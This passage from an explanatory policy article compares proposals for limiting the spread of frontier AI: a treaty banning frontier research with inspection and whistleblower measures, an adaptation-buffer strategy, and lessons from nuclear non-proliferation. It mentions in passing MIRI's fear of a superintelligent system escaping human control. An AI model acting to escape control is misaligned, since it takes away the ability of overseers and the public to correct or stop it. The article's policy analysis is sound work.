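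Unlike a visa rule, which restricts who may learn, these rules would restrict what researchers work on. A Chinese student could in principle still earn a doctorate in Pittsburgh, but neither she nor her American classmates could use their training to build a frontier model. MIRI's plan does include visa bans, but as one of the usual ways to put pressure on countries, along with sanctions.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance or make violations less likely. Companies and researchers likely to break the rules would have to declare themselves. They might then register their plans in advance, submit papers for review before publication, and work in secure rooms without personal devices. Full-time auditors could sit in their offices, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. An AI system could read a company's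 code and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors never see trade secrets.

Secret projects require other methods. Scher expects intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to be the most effective. Governments could pay informants and offer asylum to their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit.

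One way to check for secret research is to have inspectors review the code for every large training run, where they could look for methods that nobody had used before the ban. A secret team might develop a new training method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to train a large model with it, and inspectors would be watching most of those. The check fails if the team has a large cluster that nobody else knows about.

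The draft's greatest weakness is that it would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the computing power that sufficed for about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Lowering the limit might not help much, since Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one, so a secret team would struggle to tell which of its ideas were worth keeping.

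Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. In a field of 30,000 people, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 still working. They could probably do little if they were scattered among universities and homes, but they could be enough to staff a frontier developer if one government gathered them in a secret laboratory with plenty of chips.

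Automation could make controls on people less useful. Once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a capable model, and it has no employees to interview or recruit as informants. However, monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

The treaty would also limit freedom of inquiry more than any student visa rule. Scher warns that governments could misuse the checks for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He also leaves open exactly which research they should ban, which would be as hard to define as the sensitive subjects for student visas.

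An American attempt to control encryption software shows the damage such limits can do. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that the government restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption code. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and the same encryption methods now protect online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have prevented far more good than harm.

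Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up useful AI, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They think this is worth it because many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would have little reason to accept these drawbacks. Even those who agree with them have to persuade both the American and Chinese governments, because Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

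### Let capabilities spread, and prepare

Toner agrees that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, but she thinks that indefinitely preventing the spread of such capabilities is the wrong goal. The cost of building the best model in the world keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop in a couple of years.

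She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

Toner proposes using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. Hospitals and electricity companies could improve their computer security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA. Better forecasting can give defenders as much extra time as secrecy. If researchers foresee a dangerous capability six months before the first model has it, and open-weight models follow four months later, defenders have ten months to prepare. Delaying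 open releases by two months would give them twelve, and foreseeing the danger three months earlier would give them thirteen.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that limiting access becomes less feasible as more developers build advanced systems. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. Adaptation needs trained people almost everywhere. A country with few AI researchers will find it harder to anticipate attacks or protect its hospitals, so barring its students from good universities could make everyone less safe.

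AI Frontiers rejects nuclear-style control more broadly. A country with more physics PhDs can build nuclear weapons more easily, but governments do not regulate advanced degrees as they do weapons. The article instead recommends international standards bodies like the one for civil aviation.

Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of non-proliferation where they would stop, and whether they would also restrict the movement of frontier researchers between countries, as China already does. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. Proclamation 10043 arguably does all three, since President Trump used it to refuse students who had done nothing wrong, because of what some of them might do later.

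Adaptation may be too slow. Toner says she doesn't much like society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, and four months is very little time to rebuild a hospital's computer systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government has so far done little to build resilience. Building it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can impose a ban alone. Adaptation also offers little protection against a superintelligent system that escapes human control, which is what MIRI fears most. Toner excludes this danger from her argument because people have long adapted to dangerous tools but have never lived with machines smarter than they are.

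### Where the nuclear comparison helps

Much of this dispute is about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers argues that they differ in three important ways. AI is useful in almost every industry, and it has no scarce input that is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Its military value also grows gradually, so an old AI model does not transform a country's position the way even one old bomb does.

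Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She agrees that the two technologies differ greatly, but finds that the comparison can still be useful. People can take concepts such as deterrence from it, learn which mistakes to avoid, and see that governments once considered very bold ideas. In the 1940s, for instance, the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz chose works that already discussed the nuclear case in some depth, so it is not surprising that most of them drew useful lessons from it.

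According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected that American proposal, known as the Baruch Plan, as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A group of rich countries that decided whose students may learn machine learning would face the same suspicion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and each had an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

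Officials cannot inspect AI as they inspect uranium, so the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation fails on this point. Several works in the review point out that software is hard to monitor, that private companies lead AI development, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, but they give off no radiation and are harder to detect. Nuclear weapons have no counterpart to published model weights.

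Nuclear history is a poor guide to how much trained people matter in AI. Nuclear scientists cannot make a bomb without fissile material, and each new bomb needs more of it. A few AI researchers with eight chips can discover a better training method, and people anywhere can copy it within a week. One AI researcher may therefore do more to spread a capability than one weapons designer, but a rival can also adopt the method without recruiting or training anyone.

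### Which proposals fit together

Chip controls are the easiest to combine with other measures. The United States can restrict chip exports while welcoming foreign researchers, and MIRI's treaty depends on tracking chips. Toner supports chip controls that limit how many developers can build frontier models, though not as a way to keep a fixed capability from terrorists. She also favours briefly delaying the release of new open-weight models. Even AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can buy time.

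Recruitment conflicts with the treaty, at least for frontier work. A government that invites thousands of foreign researchers to build better models cannot also forbid that work, although it could employ them on safety or on defences against misuse. Toner and MIRI disagree less than they seem to, because Toner writes mainly about misuse by people and MIRI mainly about loss of control.

A broad bar on foreign students fits badly with all of these proposals except chip controls. It would turn away the people recruitment depends on and leave other countries with fewer experts to prepare their defences. It would also do little for a research ban, which has to cover people wherever they trained. Screening a few applicants with military employers fits better with the other measures, because most of those applicants would have gone home anyway.

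Exit controls could do more damage to a treaty, because the best way to discover a secret laboratory may be for someone who works there to leave and talk. Scher's proposal to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families would do little good if they need permission to leave the country.
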